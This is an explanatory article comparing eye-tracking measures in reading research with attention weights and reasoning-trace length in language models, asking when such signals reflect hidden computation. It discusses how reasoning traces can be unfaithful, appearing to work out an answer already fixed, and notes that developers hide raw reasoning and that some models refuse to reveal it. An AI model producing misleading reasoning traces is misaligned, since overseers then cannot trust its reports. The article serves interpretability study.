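# When attention patterns and reasoning traces reflect a model's hidden computation: what eye-movement research shows

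## What is visible and what is hidden in a reader and in a language model

Eye-movement researchers study where people look in a text, and for how long, as evidence of how they understand it. Large language models, AI systems that produce text one small piece at a time, leave records that researchers use in much the same way. One record is the model's attention weights, numbers that determine how much it draws on each piece of the text so far at a given step. Another is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text that many models write before they answer.

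A reading researcher might say, "She looked longer at this word, so it was harder." An engineer might say, "The model attended to this word, so it used it." Both infer a hidden computation from an allocation signal. An allocation signal is a visible record of where or for how long a system directs its resources. The hidden computation is the processing that produces the behaviour, which is mental processing in the reader and operations on long lists of numbers in the model. The word "so" marks a linking assumption, the claim that connects the signal to the computation.

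Anyone with a copy of a language model can print every number it computes, which nobody can do with a brain. The model's computation is hidden in the sense that these numbers come without labels explaining what they mean. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare interpreting them to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

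Linking assumptions are common in eye tracking. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers new to the method, distinguishes fairly direct measurements, such as the speed of an eye movement, from measurements that stand in for something else, such as a count of smiles used to gauge cheerfulness. Stand-ins can mislead when they have more than one possible cause. In one study that the guide describes, viewers looked longer at paintings they rated highly, but also at paintings they found ambiguous, and people in general look longer at things that are hard to see or understand. In reading research, the strong form of the claim that people look longer at a word when it is harder to process is known as the eye-mind assumption, which Hooge and colleagues count among the contested ones. They also warn that once a field stops debating a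 stand-in, newcomers may mistake it for the thing itself. That risk is greater with attention weights, because their name already implies that they measure attention.

No published work appears to fully compare readers with models. The evidence about readers is separate from the evidence about models, and any parallel between them is an inference that could be wrong.

### Fixations and the time they take

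When people read, their eyes move along the line in quick jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. Readers take in new visual information almost only during fixations, because the brain suppresses vision while the eyes are moving, although thinking about the text usually continues during the jump. *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search* (Rayner, 2009) gives an average fixation of 225 to 250 milliseconds in silent reading and an average saccade of seven to nine letters for readers of English. Both vary a good deal, with some fixations lasting only 50 to 75 milliseconds and others more than half a second. About 10 to 15% of skilled readers' saccades go back to text they have already passed.

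Readers' eyes move this much because vision is sharp only in the fovea, the part of the retina that covers roughly the central 2 degrees of the visual field. The parafovea surrounds the fovea and extends to about 5 degrees on either side of the point of fixation, and the periphery lies beyond it. In the parafovea, a reader can make out something of the coming word, but in much less detail.

Eye movements also take time to plan. According to Rayner, a saccade usually starts 175 to 200 milliseconds after its target is located, though this varies widely between situations. If planning takes that long in reading too, it must begin only about 25 to 75 milliseconds into an average fixation. So there is little reason to expect the eyes to stay on each word until the reader has finished processing it.

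Readers skip some words and land on others twice, so an average over all fixations is of little use for studying a particular word. Researchers instead use several measures for each word. Hooge and colleagues quote the sentence "The exhausted steward left the plane" from an experiment on rare and common words. Suppose a reader's eyes land on "steward" for 220 milliseconds, shift to a later letter of the same word for 90, go on to "left", and then jump back to "steward" for another 130. The table gives the four standard measures for this reader. Its last two columns give averages from Vasilev and Angele (2016), whose *Parafoveal preview effects* pools several dozen experiments on reading.

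| Measure | What it counts | "Steward" in the invented case | Pooled average | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-fixation duration | The first fixation on the word, whether or not others follow | 220 ms | 247 ms | 242.5 to 251.9 |
| Single-fixation duration | The fixation on a word that gets exactly one before the eyes move on | none, since there were two | 250 ms | 242.9 to 257.9 |
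| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 310 ms | 284 ms | 276.8 to 291.7 |
| Total viewing time | All fixations on the word, including later returns | 440 ms | 334 ms | 314.2 to 353.7 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the data and the statistical model. The averages come from conditions with normal preview, in which the next word was visible at the edge of vision, as in everyday reading. They describe words that experimenters chose as targets. The number of experiments behind each average ranges from 28 for total viewing time to 96 for gaze duration, so subtracting one average from another gives only a rough idea of how much time refixations and returns add.

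The measures also overlap. The 220 milliseconds of the first fixation on "steward" also count toward the gaze duration and the total, so an effect that appears in all of them is not several independent pieces of evidence. When a reader fixates a word once and never returns, all four measures are identical. Hooge and colleagues therefore advise researchers to correct for multiple comparisons and not to report only the measure that showed a significant effect.

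Readers in the experiment spent longer on "steward" than on "student", a more common word of the same length, in both first-fixation and gaze duration. This is good evidence that a word's frequency affects fixation times on average. It is much weaker evidence about why any one reader spent 310 milliseconds on a word. The word might have been rare, the reader's eyes might have first landed in a poor position on it, or the reader might have been briefly distracted.

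### Tokens, layers and one attention head

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at each position is a running sum of what the layers have added there. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. In large models, residual stream vectors can have tens of thousands of entries. An activation is a vector that the model computes at a given layer and text position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

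Most layers have two parts. One is a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. The other is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. The formula for a head comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

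The head computes three vectors from the activation at each position. The query represents the information relevant to that position, the key represents the information available there, and the value is the content that other positions can receive from it. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices, and d is the number of entries in a key. The head multiplies a query with each key to get a score, then divides by √d because scores tend to grow with the number of entries. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

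This example uses made-up numbers. The text is "The exhausted steward", with one token per word. The attention head's query at "steward" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys have four entries, so √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Score / 2 | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.27) |
| exhausted | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0.2, 0) | (0.13, 0) |
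| steward | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

The head adds up the last column and gets (0.38, 0.27). Another matrix multiplication converts that result to fit the residual stream at "steward", where later layers can use it.

This head attends mostly to "exhausted", but that token contributes least to the output because its value vector is so short. "The" contributes most, despite a weight of 0.09. Attention weights show only which tokens a head moves information from. Elhage and colleagues describe that choice as completely separable from what information the head moves and how it writes that information down.

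Two more things complicate the sentence "the model attended to this word." A model has many heads in each of its many layers, and their patterns differ, so the sentence requires picking a head or averaging over several. And above the first layer, the vector at the position of "exhausted" may also contain information about other tokens that earlier heads wrote into it, so a large weight on that position may reflect more than the word itself. These complications are part of why researchers have disputed since at least 2019 whether attention patterns explain what a model does.

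### How a reasoning trace comes about and who can read it

A model generates its reasoning trace the same way it generates any other text. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Each token in the trace is therefore an output of one step and an input to every later step. *Thinking*, part of the documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes a sample that asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, then finds that 21 divides 147 exactly. Each division after the first uses the remainder from the one before it, which the model can read from the text it has already generated.

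A reasoning trace can take part in producing the answer, so it is more likely to reflect the computation than an explanation written afterwards. But the text records only the token produced at each step, not the activations that pass through the model's layers to produce it. Later positions can also draw on activations from earlier ones through attention, so a model can carry forward information it has not written down. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

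Most people who use the leading models never see this text. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, but developers can request a summary. By default, the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only Anthropic's servers can decrypt. Some of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. According to OpenAI's documentation from the same month, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning tokens and provides summaries only to developers who opt in.

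Google, the third large American developer, follows the same pattern. According to the October 2026 version of its *Gemini thinking*, Google returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries and an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning state alongside. Google charges for the full reasoning, although customers get only the summary. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead returns the chain of thought itself with the answer, as its *Thinking Mode* explains for the model deepseek-v4-pro. Outside researchers who want to study raw traces therefore have to work with models like DeepSeek's or depend on what the other developers choose to share.

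A summary of a reasoning trace is one step further from the computation than the trace itself. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anyone who treats the summary as evidence of the computation must make two linking assumptions, that the summary reflects the trace and that the trace reflects the computation. If either is wrong, the summary can mislead. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this because they receive the full text only in encrypted form.

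In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, someone asks for the capital of France. The summary of the model's reasoning mentions the history, art and culture of Paris and considers adding a hint of the city's charm to the reply, before settling on a direct answer. The answer is one bare sentence. The model may have considered adding some charm and decided against it, or the summarizer may have had too little material and padded it, and a reader can't tell which from the summary.

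### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of the prediction, and the defendant may go to prison partly because of it.

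People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful from how useful it is. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights the words that supposedly drove each prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the odd-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who don't know how the model works can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, and anyone who did know wouldn't need one.

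They hold attention to the same standard. On their account, a heat map of attention weights is a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and it needs testing even though researchers had described attention mechanisms as "inherently interpretable".

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree, asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves things out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. If one such counterexample made a method unfaithful, every method would be unfaithful, and the word would no longer help anyone choose between them. Degrees of faithfulness may be hard to define, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact definition as an open problem. Still, reading researchers have worked for decades with measures that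 are accurate only to a degree. Rayner describes first-fixation, single-fixation and gaze duration, used together, as a reasonable though imperfect estimate of how long a word takes to process, and can explain where the imperfections come from.

### Four ways a linking assumption can fail

Those imperfections mostly concern when and where processing happens. The simple linking assumption is that processing happens when and where the signal occurs. It fails if the processing comes before the signal, comes after it, is absent although the signal occurs, or leaves no signal. Reading researchers have found cases of all four. The counterparts described below for language models are possibilities that need their own evidence.

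When readers pick up part of a word from the parafovea, they start processing it before their eyes reach it. The time they then spend looking at the word is less than the total time they spend processing it. A reasoning trace would be open to the same error if a model's activations had already fixed the answer before the first line of reasoning appeared. The trace would seem to show the model working out a decision it had already made.

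A reader may still be processing a hard word after the eyes have moved on, which Rayner calls spillover. Part of the extra processing time then appears in the next fixation, so someone using only the eye-movement record would attribute the difficulty to the wrong word. Similarly, an attention weight in a language model marks the step at which a head collects information, but the model may use that information many layers later or at a later token.

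A reader's eyes can keep fixating and moving on without the reader processing the text, as when someone reaches the bottom of a page without having taken in any of it. Hooge and colleagues report experiments in which the usual effect of word frequency on gaze duration disappeared while people's minds wandered, so people were fixating the words without processing them normally. In a language model, the equivalent could be a large attention weight on a position that has almost no information to pass on, like "exhausted" in the example above, or a paragraph of reasoning that has no influence on the answer.

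Some processing does not show up in eye movements or attention weights. Readers fixate about 85% of content words, but only about 35% of function words such as "the" and "of" and about a quarter of words with two or three letters, yet they understand the sentence. In a language model, part of this gap comes from the architecture. The feed-forward blocks do a large share of the computation but have no attention weights, so even a complete record of every attention head would not show what happens inside them.

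The four can also occur together, as when a reader skips a word. Rayner gives good reason to think readers process a skipped word mainly during the fixation before the skip, and to some extent after it. The word has no fixation time of its own, part of the processing happens early, and the time it takes is recorded as fixation time on the neighbouring words.

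## Whether time spent shows what is being processed

The simplest way to use an eye-movement record is to treat the time a reader spends looking at a word as the time the word took to process. In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published a theory of reading with two assumptions that together would justify this. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982) summarizes both before criticizing them. The immediacy assumption is that readers complete all possible processing of a word while they are looking at it, and the eye-mind assumption is that they process only the word they are looking at. Researchers often use "eye-mind assumption" for the looser idea that longer looks mean harder words.

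Gaze duration equals the time a reader spends processing a word only if both the immediacy and eye-mind assumptions hold. If immediacy fails, readers finish processing a word while looking at later ones, and if the eye-mind assumption fails, they also process a word's neighbours while looking at it.

Just, Carpenter and Woolley (1982), in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension*, describe immediacy as processing each word as far as possible as soon as the reader encounters it. This includes recognizing the word, choosing a meaning, working out its grammatical role and fitting it into the text so far. In their example, "The old train the young", a listener has usually taken "old" as an adjective and "train" as a noun after three words, and then has to start again because the sentence is about old people who train young ones. The qualification "as far as possible" makes immediacy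 more believable but also harder to refute, because if some processing turns out to happen later, a defender can always reply that it wasn't possible earlier.

### The evidence for the stopwatch

*Real Reading Behavior* (Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, 1980) describes the data behind the theory. Fourteen undergraduates read 15 short passages on science and technology from *Newsweek* and *Time*. Just and Carpenter averaged the gaze duration on each word across the readers, then used multiple regression to estimate how much each of 17 properties added to it with the others held constant. Together, the properties accounted for 72% of the variance in the averages. By their estimate, readers looked 52 milliseconds longer for each extra syllable and 53 milliseconds longer for each step down a logarithmic scale of word frequency. A full stop after the word added about 73 milliseconds.

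Carpenter and Just also checked whether readers were still processing a word after moving on to the next one. A word's own length and frequency accounted for 23.8% of the variance in its gaze duration, while the previous word's length and frequency accounted for only 0.4%. That is good evidence for immediacy in these data, although later researchers found much larger effects of neighbouring words.

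Thibadeau and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program. It works on a word in cycles, applying every rule that fits, and fetches the next word only when no more rules apply. The number of cycles is meant to match the gaze duration. But the program needed an exception for seven very common words, including "the", "of" and "and", which readers often skip. For these, it drops the current word at once and moves on, and it can do so before the eyes reach the word, using expectation and peripheral vision. So although the program was built on the eye-mind assumption, it had to process some words that the reader was not looking at.

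A further test shows how much the meaning of reading times depends on the task. Just and colleagues had students read the same passages one word at a time, pressing a button for each new word. In one version, each word appeared in its normal place on the line and vanished when the next one came up. The time between presses correlated at 0.57 with the gaze durations from the eye-tracking study. In another version, the words stayed on the screen, which let students press the button before reading each word. Some pressed it three or four times in quick succession and then read the whole group, so the time between presses no longer showed how long they had spent on each word, even though they were still reading the same texts for meaning.

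### More fixations or longer ones

In a similar eye-tracking study, Kliegl and colleagues had six college graduates read the opening of Albert Camus's novel *The Plague*, which gave 1,192 words to analyse. Their main objection is that gaze duration combines how many times a reader fixates a word with how long each fixation lasts.

In an invented example, ten people read a sentence, and every fixation lasts exactly 240 milliseconds. Five of them skip the word "the" and five fixate it once, so the average gaze duration for "the" is 120 milliseconds. Five fixate "thermostat" once and five fixate it twice, so the average for "thermostat" is 360 milliseconds. The second average is three times the first, even though every fixation lasted the same amount of time.

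Kliegl and colleagues tried to predict average gaze durations in the Camus data from each word's length in letters, its frequency, whether it was a function word, and its position in the line and the sentence. They then repeated the analysis on different subsets of words.

| Words in the analysis | Variance in gaze duration that the word properties explain |
|---|---|
| All words | 49% |
| Leaving out words with more than one fixation | 39% |
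| Leaving out words with no fixation | 16% |
| Only words with exactly one fixation | 5% |
| All words, after removing the effect of the number of fixations | 11% |

Most of the variance in gaze duration came from whether readers skipped a word, fixated it once or fixated it twice. For a word fixated exactly once, gaze duration is the length of that fixation, and the word's properties explained very little of its variance.

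The number of fixations might still reflect difficulty, since readers may need a second look to recognize a rare word. Kliegl and colleagues accept this, but they also give a non-linguistic cause. When the eyes land near one end of a long word, a second fixation becomes more likely because the letters at the other end are hard to see. Skipped words are also a problem, because they count as taking no processing time.

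Averaging across readers makes the problem worse. Kliegl simulated readers with no knowledge of language by scattering fixations over a text semi-randomly, using only the typical lengths of readers' eye movements. Longer words still had longer gaze durations, because a long word is a bigger target. The correlation between word length and average gaze duration was 0.47 with two simulated readers and 0.77 with eight. Researchers who find a strong correlation in real data should therefore compare it with the correlation from such a simulation, not with zero.

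Long words also tend to be rare, so it is hard to separate the effects of length and frequency in a regression. In the Camus text, the number of syllables and word frequency correlated at 0.62. When Kliegl and colleagues entered the number of syllables first, frequency explained a further 12% of the variance. When they measured length in letters instead, frequency added only 3%. An estimate such as 53 milliseconds per step of frequency therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure length.

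These objections weaken the case for using fixation time to measure processing time, but they don't show that fixation times are unrelated to language. Kliegl and colleagues acknowledge that language may have played a larger part in Just and Carpenter's data, because those readers had harder texts and had to recall each passage afterwards. Word frequency also had a statistically significant effect on the length of single fixations in the Camus data, though it explained only about 1% of the variance. Fixations vary for many reasons, so a difference of 20 or 30 milliseconds between rare and common words can be reliable on average and still account for little of that variation.

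### Direct and indirect control

Researchers distinguish two explanations for how long a reader fixates on a word. Under direct control, processing of the fixated word determines how long the fixation lasts. Under indirect control, something else does, such as a general pace that the reader adjusts to the difficulty of the passage. Indirect control could easily look like direct control in a comparison of whole passages, because fixations would be longer on average in the harder passage even if the length of any particular fixation carried no information about the word. To find out whether a word affects the fixation on it, researchers therefore had to change the text while people were reading.

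Direct control doesn't have to involve language either. The eyes might stay longer on a faint word just because its letters are hard to make out. *Return sweeps in reading* lists three theories that give language a very limited role or none, including a race model in which an early group of eye movements starts without any influence from the fixated text.

*Reading Disappearing Text*, published in 2003, describes an experiment that separates seeing a word from recognizing it. People read sentences that contained either a rare or a common target word. In one condition the text stayed in place, and in the other each word vanished 60 milliseconds after the reader's eyes landed on it. Even when the words vanished, readers looked reliably longer at the place where a rare word had been than at the place where a common word had been, although they were looking at a blank for most of that time. If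 they had needed the extra time to take in the letters, the difference should have shrunk or disappeared.

This is strong evidence that recognition affects when the eyes move on. It is odd evidence for using looking time to measure processing, because the time spent looking at a blank still reflects the word that was there, even though the blank gives the reader nothing to read. *Eye movements when reading disappearing text* (2004), a follow-up in which words either vanished or were replaced by a mask, found effects of both word recognition and the continued intake of visual information. It found no gap effect, the usual tendency of the eyes to move sooner when the thing they are fixating disappears, so the blank itself apparently did not hurry readers along.

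Dambacher, Slattery and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for direct control of eye movements during reading*, did the reverse and made words appear late. Their computer tracked the reader's eyes and kept words covered with letter masks for a short time after the eyes reached them. Suppose a fixation would normally last 240 milliseconds and the word appears 100 milliseconds late. If a timer had set the fixation's length in advance, it would still last 240 milliseconds, and the reader would see the word for only 140. If the eyes leave only after some processing of the word, the fixation should last about 340.

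In both of their experiments, fixations lengthened by nearly the same amount as the delay. That fits direct control well, but it does not show what kind of processing the eye movement depends on, because recognizing a word and detecting some of its letters would both start late if the text appeared late. The disappearing-text experiment helps because letter detection alone cannot easily explain a difference between rare and common words.

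One group of short fixations did not follow the rule. Dambacher and colleagues attribute them to rapid eye movements away from places where the eyes had landed badly, triggered by low-level visual information rather than recognition of the word. Someone who treated such a fixation as the time the word took to process would conclude that the word was easy, when the reader had hardly begun to recognize it.

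Other researchers give these short fixations more weight. *The Influence of Content Meaningfulness on Eye Movements across Tasks* reports that experiments with delayed onset typically produce two populations of fixations. Some outlast the delay and lengthen with it. Others end before the delay is over and do not lengthen, which suggests that they are not under cognitive control. The paper presents this as evidence against models such as E-Z Reader, in which recognizing a word triggers most or all eye movements, and for models such as SWIFT, in which difficulty only delays some of them.

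### Two mechanisms with the same effect

E-Z Reader is a family of computer models that simulate a reader's eye movements, and Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner (2012), in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, describe a recent version. Attention in the model goes to one word at a time. Processing of the word begins with a familiarity check, an early stage of recognition that signals that the word's meaning is about to become available. The average time it takes, in milliseconds, is

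familiarity check = 104 − 3.5 × ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability

Frequency is how often the word occurs per million words of printed text, and ln is the natural logarithm. Predictability is the probability that people guess the word correctly from the text before it. The simulated reader guesses the word with that same probability, and when it does, the check takes no time.

When the familiarity check is complete, the model's simulated reader begins to program an eye movement to the next word. This takes 150 milliseconds on average, and for most of that time a new command can still cancel the movement. Meanwhile, the reader moves on to lexical access, the stage at which the word's meaning becomes available, which takes about a third as long as the familiarity check. When lexical access ends, attention shifts to the next word, usually before the eyes get there, and the reader starts to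 fit the meaning into the sentence. If this fails, the eyes can turn back.

Reichle and colleagues call the familiarity check a "cheat" that people acquire while learning to read. Eye movements take a long time to prepare, so a reader who waited for the meaning before preparing one would lose time on every word. Starting early works well as long as the meaning nearly always arrives before the eyes leave. In this model, a long fixation usually reflects a slow familiarity check or slow programming of the eye movement. The time needed for lexical access doesn't affect when the eyes leave, unless something goes wrong later. So even in a model with very direct control, fixation time doesn't measure how long the reader spent on the meaning.

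*SWIFT* (Engbert, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2005) instead assumes that readers process several words at once, fastest near the point of fixation and more slowly to either side. Each word has an activation level, a single number unrelated to the activations in a language model. It rises as processing begins and falls back to zero as recognition finishes, and rarer words reach a higher peak. A word's activation determines how likely it is to be the eyes' next target, so the model can skip a word, fixate it again or return to it by the same mechanism.

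A separate mechanism decides when to move. A random timer issues commands for new eye movements, on average 179 milliseconds apart, whether or not the reader has recognized anything. Activation of the fixated word can postpone the next command:

time until the next command = random interval + 2.62 × recent activation

Recent activation is an average over roughly the last 376 milliseconds, because word recognition is slower than the part of the brain that generates eye movements. That window is longer than most fixations, so it often includes time when the eyes were still on the previous word. After each command, the model takes about 108 milliseconds to prepare the movement before selecting a target, and a new command during this time cancels the old one.

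The table compares a rare word that occurs once per million words with a common one that occurs 1,000 times per million. Neither is predictable from context. The E-Z Reader times are based on its published values and leave out preview and the limits of vision. The SWIFT times also use published values, but with invented activation levels of 20 for the rare word and 10 for the common one.

| Model | Step | Rare word | Common word |
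|---|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | Familiarity check | 104 ms | 80 ms |
| E-Z Reader | Programming the eye movement | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| E-Z Reader | Total | 254 ms | 230 ms |
| SWIFT | Random interval, on average | 179 ms | 179 ms |
| SWIFT | Delay from activation | 52 ms | 26 ms |
| SWIFT | Total | 231 ms | 205 ms |

The totals measure slightly different things, so only the differences between rare and common words are worth comparing, which are 24 milliseconds in one model and 26 in the other. In E-Z Reader, the eyes stay on the rare word because the signal to leave comes later. In SWIFT, the eyes would leave anyway, but the rare word delays them. A researcher could not tell which had happened from the two average fixation times alone.

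Both models have done reasonably well on real data. According to *How does vertical reading affect saccade programming and lexical processing*, longer fixations on rare words have become a key benchmark for such models. Engbert and colleagues fitted SWIFT to the eye movements of 222 people reading 144 German sentences, and it reproduced the effects of both word length and word frequency across the sentences as a whole. On target words chosen so that length and frequency were unrelated, the simulated readers still fixated rare words longer, but the difference was considerably smaller than in real readers.

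The experiments with delayed words do not settle the matter either. Fixations that lengthen by the full delay fit E-Z Reader, because its familiarity check cannot finish until the word appears. Short fixations that are unaffected by the delay are easier to explain with a timer. SWIFT can also readily explain some eye movements after a poor landing, because in that model a correction starts as soon as the eyes land on the wrong word.

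A single short fixation normally means in E-Z Reader that the familiarity check finished quickly, but in SWIFT the timer may have run out early. Even if E-Z Reader is right, one fixation is weak evidence about one word, because the duration of the familiarity check varies at random in the model, with a standard deviation of 22% of its average. For the rare word in the table, that is about 23 milliseconds, nearly as much as the difference between the rare word and the common one.

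Reichle and colleagues suggest that an early stage of recognition may trigger eye movements only in reading and similar highly practised tasks. If so, the link between looking time and processing comes partly from years of practice, and researchers cannot assume that it holds when the same person searches a picture. They have even less reason to assume that it holds for a language model, which learned to produce text in a completely different way.

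### Reasoning tokens and human response times

A language model's closest counterpart to looking time is the length of its reasoning trace, which researchers usually measure in tokens. Developers can often get the token count even when they cannot see the trace itself.

The number of tokens in a reasoning trace is a fair guide to how much computation the model carried out, which gives it a clear advantage over looking time. Each new token requires one pass through the same stack of layers. Later passes take somewhat more computation because the attention heads have more positions to compare. But a model can't spend longer on a difficult token, as a reader can on a difficult word, so it can only write more tokens. Kliegl and colleagues found that gaze duration depended mostly on the number of fixations, and in a reasoning trace nearly all of the variation in computation has to come from the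 number of tokens. In both cases, the next question is what makes the number go up.

Time spent partly reflects how difficult a problem is. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared the length of a reasoning model's traces with the time people took on the same problems. In the preprint, which covers four areas of reasoning, trace length predicted human response times. Within a task, the problems that took people longer also got longer traces, as did the kinds of problem that people found more demanding across tasks. MIT News reported the study's publication in *PNAS* in November 2025.

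*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, reports a similar result, but without human times for comparison. Average token use rose roughly exponentially with item difficulty, and essentially every model produced longer traces on harder items. The token totals include the question as well as the response, so longer questions could account for some of the increase.

Word length caused the same confusion in reading research. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) addresses it. Abductive reasoning means finding the most likely explanation for something, and here people and models chose between given answers. People took longer on longer items (a correlation of 0.67 between length and response time), as expected, since they had to read the question first. The researchers removed the effect of question length from both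 the response times and the token counts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, a highly significant relation between the two remained.

Another worry is that a model may just be wordy, and that the length of its traces matches human times by coincidence. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tests this with arithmetic, partly by comparing sums that require carrying a digit, such as 47 + 38, with sums that do not, such as 42 + 36. People took significantly longer on the carrying sums when the numbers were written as digits, but not when they were written as words. GPT-OSS-120B also used significantly more tokens on the carrying sums when the numbers were written as digits, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B reproduced the human pattern less well. General wordiness would not explain why the extra tokens appeared on particular sums.

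The same study varied a setting that lets users request low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the match between trace length and human times did not change. This gives some support for comparing trace lengths between problems at one setting. But comparing raw token counts from runs at different settings would be a mistake, because the setting depends on the user and not on the problem.

Trace length does not always match human effort. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on 50 pseudowords, letter strings that look like words but have no meaning, and averaged each model's token count over three runs per item. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote longer traces for the items that took people longer, but the results as a whole did not support a general match between token counts and human effort. This may be because people judge a pseudoword by its sound and spelling, without reasoning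 through steps that a model could write down. If so, trace length may follow human effort mainly on problems that people also solve in steps.

All of these human comparisons relate response time to token count, and both are allocation signals. Agreement between them cannot show that either measures the hidden computation, because both might rise with difficulty for different reasons, as fixation times do in E-Z Reader and SWIFT.

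A language model's reasoning could end through either kind of mechanism. It typically ends when the model generates a token that closes the trace. The probability of that token might jump once the model's activations have settled on an answer, which would resemble the trigger in E-Z Reader. Or training might have given the model a typical length for each kind of problem, with signs of difficulty delaying the ending, which would be closer to the timer in SWIFT. Harder problems would get longer traces under both mechanisms, but the end of the trace would be a sign that the model had just reached its answer only if the model used a trigger.

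### The same problem on different attempts

Comparing different problems can also hide how time varies between attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates two relationships. Registration is the tendency to take longer on harder problems. Allocation, as Wang uses the word, is whether failed or successful attempts at the same problem take longer.

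Wang analysed a public set of problems with results from both people and models. People and all five reasoning models took longer on harder problems. But when a model got a problem wrong, it spent more tokens than when it got the same problem right, whereas people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. A model uses about 500 tokens on an easy problem and 2,000 on a hard one, while people take 10 seconds and 40 seconds, so both increase fourfold. On the hard problem, though, the model's wrong attempts are longer than its correct ones, averaging 2,600 tokens compared with 1,600, while people's wrong attempts are shorter, averaging 30 seconds compared with 45. This reversal doesn't appear in the averages for each problem.

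Given Wang's results, a trace from one of these models that is unusually long compared with other attempts at the same problem is a reason to doubt the answer more. With a colleague, it may be reasonable to take a long time spent on a problem as a sign of care. It is less clear why the model uses the extra tokens. It may keep trying because it has not found a solution, or it may find the right answer and then abandon it after further reasoning. The token count would be high in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

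A total is even less informative about a particular step. At one step of the greatest-common-divisor problem in Anthropic's sample, a model could write "462 divided by 147 is 3, with a remainder of 21" or just "remainder 21". The longer version uses several times as many tokens to reach the same number. The extra tokens might help by giving the model intermediate results, or they might be a matter of style. The longest paragraph of a trace also isn't necessarily where the model did the hardest part of the problem. A decisive choice, such as which method to use, can take a single token, and that token requires about as much computation as the word "the".

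To locate the difficult steps, a researcher would need a measure from inside the model, such as the number of layers a token's vector passes through before the model's prediction for the next token stops changing. If the predictions that took more layers to settle were concentrated in the long paragraphs, a paragraph's length would be some evidence of effort at that point in the trace. If they were just as common in the short paragraphs, the length of the whole trace could still indicate which problems are hard, but paragraph length would be a poor guide to where the model dealt with the difficulty.

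## Processing that begins before the visible signal arrives

Readers often start to process a word before their eyes reach it because they glimpse it at the edge of clear vision, an effect called parafoveal preview. Reading researchers have been able to measure this early processing since the 1970s. A model's reasoning trace could lag behind its activations in the same way, and language model researchers have more recently begun to look for such a lag.

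### Changing a word before the eyes reach it

The psychologist Keith Rayner introduced the boundary technique in 1975. In an experiment using it, a computer tracks a reader's eyes across a sentence such as "They rented a small cottage near the lake" and treats the space before "cottage" as an invisible boundary. In one condition, the sentence looks normal throughout. In the other, the screen initially shows "They rented a small fdiuekl near the lake." The computer replaces "fdiuekl" with "cottage" during the saccade that crosses the boundary. Most readers don't notice the change because the brain suppresses vision during a saccade.

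In both conditions, the reader's eyes land on "cottage". The conditions differ only in what the reader could make out beforehand. If readers spend less time on "cottage" after seeing the real word from a distance, they must have started processing it before they looked at it.

Vasilev and Angele pooled 93 experiments that used this technique. The table gives their estimates of how much less time readers spent on a word after a normal preview than after seeing an uninformative mask in its place.

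| Measure | Time saved by previewing the next word | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-fixation duration | 26 ms | 22.3 to 29.6 |
| Single-fixation duration | 33 ms | 25.0 to 40.4 |
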